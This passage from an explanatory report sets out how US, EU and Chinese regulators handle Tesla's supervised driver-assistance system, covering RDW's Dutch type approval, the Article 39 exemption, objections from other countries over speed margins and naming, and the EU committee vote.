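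PolicySoup's *Stay in Your Lane Act* page still showed the Senate bill in committee in June 2026, and FastDemocracy's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* page listed no action after the February subcommittee vote. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027. In May, a House committee approved rules for automated commercial vehicles as part of a $580 billion transport bill, but the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) doubted whether Congress would agree on broader legislation.

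### New federal rules for cars without drivers

NHTSA is also writing its own rules. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, said in July 2026 that the agency would define "behavioral competencies" for autonomous vehicles and tests to measure them. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) links the plan to recent failures, including Waymo cars that drove through construction zones at speed. Morrison wants the standards to be objective enough that a manufacturer can be certain whether its vehicle passes, and he hopes to finish them before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

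In June the agency proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in vehicles that no human will ever drive. Morrison argues that such cars should meet the same performance requirements without equipment meant for a human driver, such as mirrors. The proposed change would help Tesla sell and operate the Cybercab.

Neither plan covers FSD (Supervised), because the law treats the human as the driver. But if NHTSA can test how well driverless cars handle construction zones or school buses, it could run the same tests on Level 2 cars, such as a privately owned Tesla with FSD switched on, and use the results as evidence in a defect investigation.

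## Approval before sale in Europe and China

In the European Union, Tesla had to convince a vehicle authority that FSD (Supervised) was safe before customers could use it. The Dutch authority, RDW, approved the system on 10 April 2026, and eleven other EU countries have since accepted its decision. Under pressure from European governments, Tesla changed the system's name, speed settings and attention warnings, but no government confined the system to particular roads.

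### How type approval works

Under *type approval*, a manufacturer gives an authority documents and test vehicles for a new type of car or component. The authority tests them against the regulations and, if they pass, issues a certificate normally valid in all 27 EU countries. If a later software update changes something that was approved, the manufacturer has to go back to the authority.

In Europe, Tesla has to supply evidence of safety before sale, while in the United States NHTSA has to find evidence of a defect after sale. RDW says European cars run different software, so the two versions are "not comparable one-to-one". American crashes and Tesla's American safety statistics are therefore both weaker evidence about how safe the European version is.

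### What UN Regulation 171 requires

The main European rules for systems like Tesla's are in UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024. It covers *driver control assistance systems*, which are Level 2 systems.

The manufacturer has to declare the system's boundaries, which in effect define its domain, and explain which of them the car can detect. When the car detects that it has reached a boundary, it has to notify the driver and end its assistance in a way the driver can control. The manufacturer sets most of the boundaries, so it can include nearly all roads in the domain. A boundary based on visibility works only if the car detects conditions such as fog.

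The car must also monitor whether the driver is engaged and give increasingly strong warnings if not. If the driver still does not respond, the car must stop itself. The regulation originally required the driver to start or confirm manoeuvres such as lane changes, but later amendments let the system start some of them itself on motorways. After approval, the manufacturer must report to the authority at least once a year on how the system performs.

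The regulation therefore has no general domain limit, but it restricts some functions by road type. According to Traficom (2026), Finland's transport agency, existing rules allow a system to let drivers take their hands off the wheel only on motorways. Tesla wanted hands-off driving in towns and on rural roads too, so it needed an exemption.

### The exemption route

Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law lets an authority approve new technology that conflicts with existing rules. The manufacturer has to show that it is at least as safe as those rules require. Traficom describes three ways in which Tesla's system departs from them:

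- The driver does not have to hold the wheel, even away from motorways.
- The car can adapt its speed to other traffic when it is unsure of the speed limit.
- One neural network does work that the rules assign to separate functions.

An approval under Article 39 is provisional and at first valid only in the country that grants it. Other EU countries can accept it or wait. The European Commission then drafts a decision for the whole EU, and national representatives vote on it in the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles. Approval requires votes in favor from at least 15 countries that together have at least 65% of the EU's population. Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that if the committee rejects the draft, the national approvals lapse after six months.

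The vote also affects other carmakers. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels road safety group, points out in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* that authorisation would oblige the Commission to propose changes to Regulation 171. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which any manufacturer could use the technology. ETSC objects that the committee is making a major policy decision in private.

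Ford used the same route for BlueCruise, but its approval covers hands-off driving only on motorways. Tesla's approval is much wider. An RDW manager said drivers could use the system in all road conditions, including narrow streets and paths used by cyclists (Alvarez, 2026, *Dutch regulator RDW notifies EU of plan to approve Tesla FSD (Supervised)*).

### What RDW tested

RDW spent more than 18 months assessing the system. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes over 1,000 test runs and more than 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including in busy city traffic and extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system on. It compared test cars using FSD with recent Teslas that met European safety rules but lacked FSD, and its own data experts reviewed Tesla's statistics.

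This is a much fairer comparison than the one with the average American car, but 1.8 million kilometres is a short distance for measuring a collision rate. Tesla's European customers have had about one collision per 2.1 million kilometres of manual driving. At that rate, the test cars had a 42% chance of finishing without a collision even if FSD made no difference. RDW's conclusion must depend mainly on its test runs and on near misses. RDW has not published the detailed results because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it.

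In June 2026, Reuters reported that Tesla had also given RDW its self-published safety statistics, which independent researchers called misleading (NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026)). The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, agreed that people could doubt Tesla's claims but said the claims had played no part in the assessment (Nieuws.nl's *Karremans zet vraagtekens bij claim Tesla, maar zonder gevolgen* (2026)). RDW denied that Tesla had misled it.

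However, RDW later softened its own claim. When it announced the approval, it called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems" because of its strict driver monitoring. After the parliamentary debate in June, it wrote "at least as safe". The second wording is closer to what Article 39 requires.

Dutch drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to grip it immediately, and they must keep watching the road. If they repeatedly fail to pay attention, the car temporarily blocks the system. RDW also requires Tesla to report every month instead of every year, which should help the regulator notice a problem introduced by an update.

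### Objections from other countries

Traficom published the most detailed public assessment by a national authority. Its view was positive overall: it found that the system often made safer decisions than a human driver and reacted faster in many situations. But it doubted whether a driver could correct a sudden mistake by the system in time, particularly on ice or at high speed.

A driver whose hands are off the wheel has to grip it before steering, perhaps while the system is turning it. If that adds half a second, a car at 80 km/h travels another 11 metres. Traficom noted that some Teslas have an unusually shaped wheel that may be harder to grab. It also questioned overtaking on two-way roads with bends and hills. Tesla acknowledges in its manual that the system does not work optimally on sharply curving roads, yet the software can overtake there.

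The most widespread objection concerned speed. Drivers could set the system to exceed the detected limit by up to 50%, or 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. Tesla argued that the car might otherwise go too slowly after misreading a sign, and that keeping strictly to the limit could disrupt faster traffic. The first argument is reasonable, but a driver could use the same setting to speed deliberately. With the same reaction time and braking as in the earlier examples, a car travelling at 55 km/h just stops in time for a pedestrian who steps out 40 metres ahead, while a car travelling at 75 km/h hits the pedestrian at about 64 km/h.

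Officials in several Nordic countries also feared that the name "Full Self-Driving" would mislead drivers. France was concerned about speed and driver monitoring and at first said it would oppose the system in its existing form. Germany offered to support the system if Tesla changed the name and limited the speed margin to 10%, according to IT之家's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026).

Tesla made both changes. In October 2026 it renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that RDW approved the lower margin on 3 November at Tesla's request. The margin also returns to zero each time the car starts, so drivers who want to speed must choose to do so on each trip. Jakobi adds that the car now gives attention warnings earlier and requires hands on the wheel above 130 km/h. Few EU countries allow higher speeds, so this rule will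 matter mostly on German motorways.

These changes do not address ETSC's broader objection. In a June letter to national ministers, ETSC wrote that independent research had found no safety benefit from this kind of assistance beyond the crash-avoidance technology that EU law already requires. It also asked why countries should adopt the system while NHTSA was investigating the American version for running red lights and failing to warn drivers in poor visibility. RDW can reply that the European software is different, but it has not publicly explained whether the differences affect those faults, which ministers would need to know.

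### The European and American versions

| | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Tesla Assisted Driving | Full Self-Driving (Supervised) |
| Roads | Nearly all types | Nearly all types |
| Speed above the limit | At most 10%, reset at every start | No cap set by a regulator |
| Hands on the wheel | Required above 130 km/h | Not required in newer cars |
| Hardware | HW4 only | HW4, with older software on HW3 |
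| Reports to the authority | Monthly to RDW | Individual crashes to NHTSA |

The European restrictions mostly govern the car's speed and how closely it monitors the driver. The speed cap should protect people outside the car on every road. But drivers in Europe can still use the system without holding the wheel at an unfamiliar junction or on a street full of cyclists.

### The position in December 2026

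Italy provisionally approved FSD (Supervised) on 20 November, after what its transport minister, Matteo Salvini, called a technical feasibility check (Sky TG24, *Tesla, da Mit ok a omologazione provvisoria sistema guida assistita*, 2026). *Italy Becomes the 12th European Country to Approve Tesla's FSD* (Herger, 2026) describes Italy as the first large EU country to do so.

| Country | Position in early December |
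|---|---|
| Netherlands | Granted the original approval on 10 April |
| Belgium, Denmark, Estonia, Lithuania | Accepted it by 12 June |
| Croatia | Accepted it by early November, after raising concerns about speed |
| Latvia | Accepted it in October |
| Italy | Provisional approval on 20 November |
| Czechia, Finland, Slovakia, Slovenia | Appear to have accepted it |
| Germany | Has not accepted it nationally, but supports EU approval |
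| France | Has not accepted it nationally, but will vote for EU approval |
| Greece | Announced a bill in May to authorise the system |
| Sweden | Raised concerns about speed; does not appear to have accepted it |

The entries for the four countries marked "appear" are inferred from a link in Jakobi's article to an online approval tracker, which seems to encode each country's status.

France announced its support on 4 December, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). France has asked Tesla to monitor the French rollout more closely and respond promptly to drivers' feedback. The committee meets on 15 December, and a vote is on its draft agenda for the first time. *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the committee discussed the system at two earlier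 meetings without voting.

Tesla may still fall short. If the tracker is right and all twelve countries that accepted the approval vote yes, along with Germany and France, Tesla would have 14 votes representing about 62% of the EU's population. Any other country could provide the fifteenth vote, but only Spain, Poland or Romania is large enough to lift the population share above 65% by itself. A vote is also not certain. Jakobi reports that, according to a letter from the Commission, everyone involved still considers further technical changes necessary to resolve safety concerns.

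### What European roads have shown so far

According to RDW, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system by mid-June "without any relevant incidents". Stockopedia's *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval* gives Tesla's own count as 23.6 million kilometres, with no collisions on motorways and three on smaller roads. RDW did not define "relevant" and may have considered the three collisions minor or unrelated to the system.

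At the European rate for manually driven Teslas, we would expect about 11 collisions over that distance. Three collisions is an encouraging result and fits the later figures for Europe as a whole, but it is unclear which roads and drivers either set of figures represents. The Dutch drivers were also new to the system. The American studies of Volvo and Tesla drivers found that some people supervised less carefully after a few weeks, so the first two months may be unusually safe.

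The distance is much too short to judge the risk of death, because the Dutch rate of roughly five deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres implies only about 0.1 deaths over that distance.

Collision counts also miss errors that hurt nobody. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* cites an April clip from a Dutch driver, who says the car ignored a solid white line and changed lanes for no clear reason. One clip cannot show how often this happens. ETSC also points out that Europe has no equivalent of the NTSB, so the public may never get a detailed independent account of what the driver and the software did in a serious crash.

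### China

A carmaker in China also needs government approval for a model before selling it. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology tightened its rules for driver assistance in April 2025, weeks after a Xiaomi car that had been using such a system crashed and killed three people. The ministry told carmakers not to advertise Level 2 systems as "autonomous" or "smart" driving, and not to test unfinished software on customers. Tesla's gradual release of FSD Beta to American owners would be hard to reconcile with these rules.

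In September 2025 the ministry published a draft of a mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems. The draft covers driver monitoring and tests on tracks and public roads, and would apply to newly approved models from 1 January 2027. Tesla's new software reached Chinese customers four weeks before that proposed date.

Tesla began rolling out Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in China on 4 December 2026 under the name Tesla Assisted Driving. AsiaOne's *Tesla rolls out assisted-driving upgrade in China in regulatory breakthrough* (2026) describes the rollout as a major step in a long-delayed effort. The first release covers ten model variants, according to 界面新闻's *特斯拉辅助驾驶落地中国市场，首批覆盖10款车型* (2026).

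Until then, Tesla had offered Chinese drivers mainly supervised navigation on motorways. The new software can also turn at junctions, drive through them and steer around obstacles, much like version 14 in the United States. Faisal (2026), in *Tesla Finally Pushes Its FSD-Based Assisted Driving to Owners in China*, reports that the software costs 64,000 yuan, about $9,600, works only on cars with HW4 and has partial regulatory approval. Musk told shareholders on 3 December that he expected approval in China and the EU within the month.

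The new version has not been on Chinese roads long enough to have a crash record. The main compliance evidence concerns Autopilot. In January 2024, Tesla recalled about 1.6 million cars in China because drivers could misuse the automatic steering. It sent the cars a software update with stronger warnings, as it had in the United States a month earlier.
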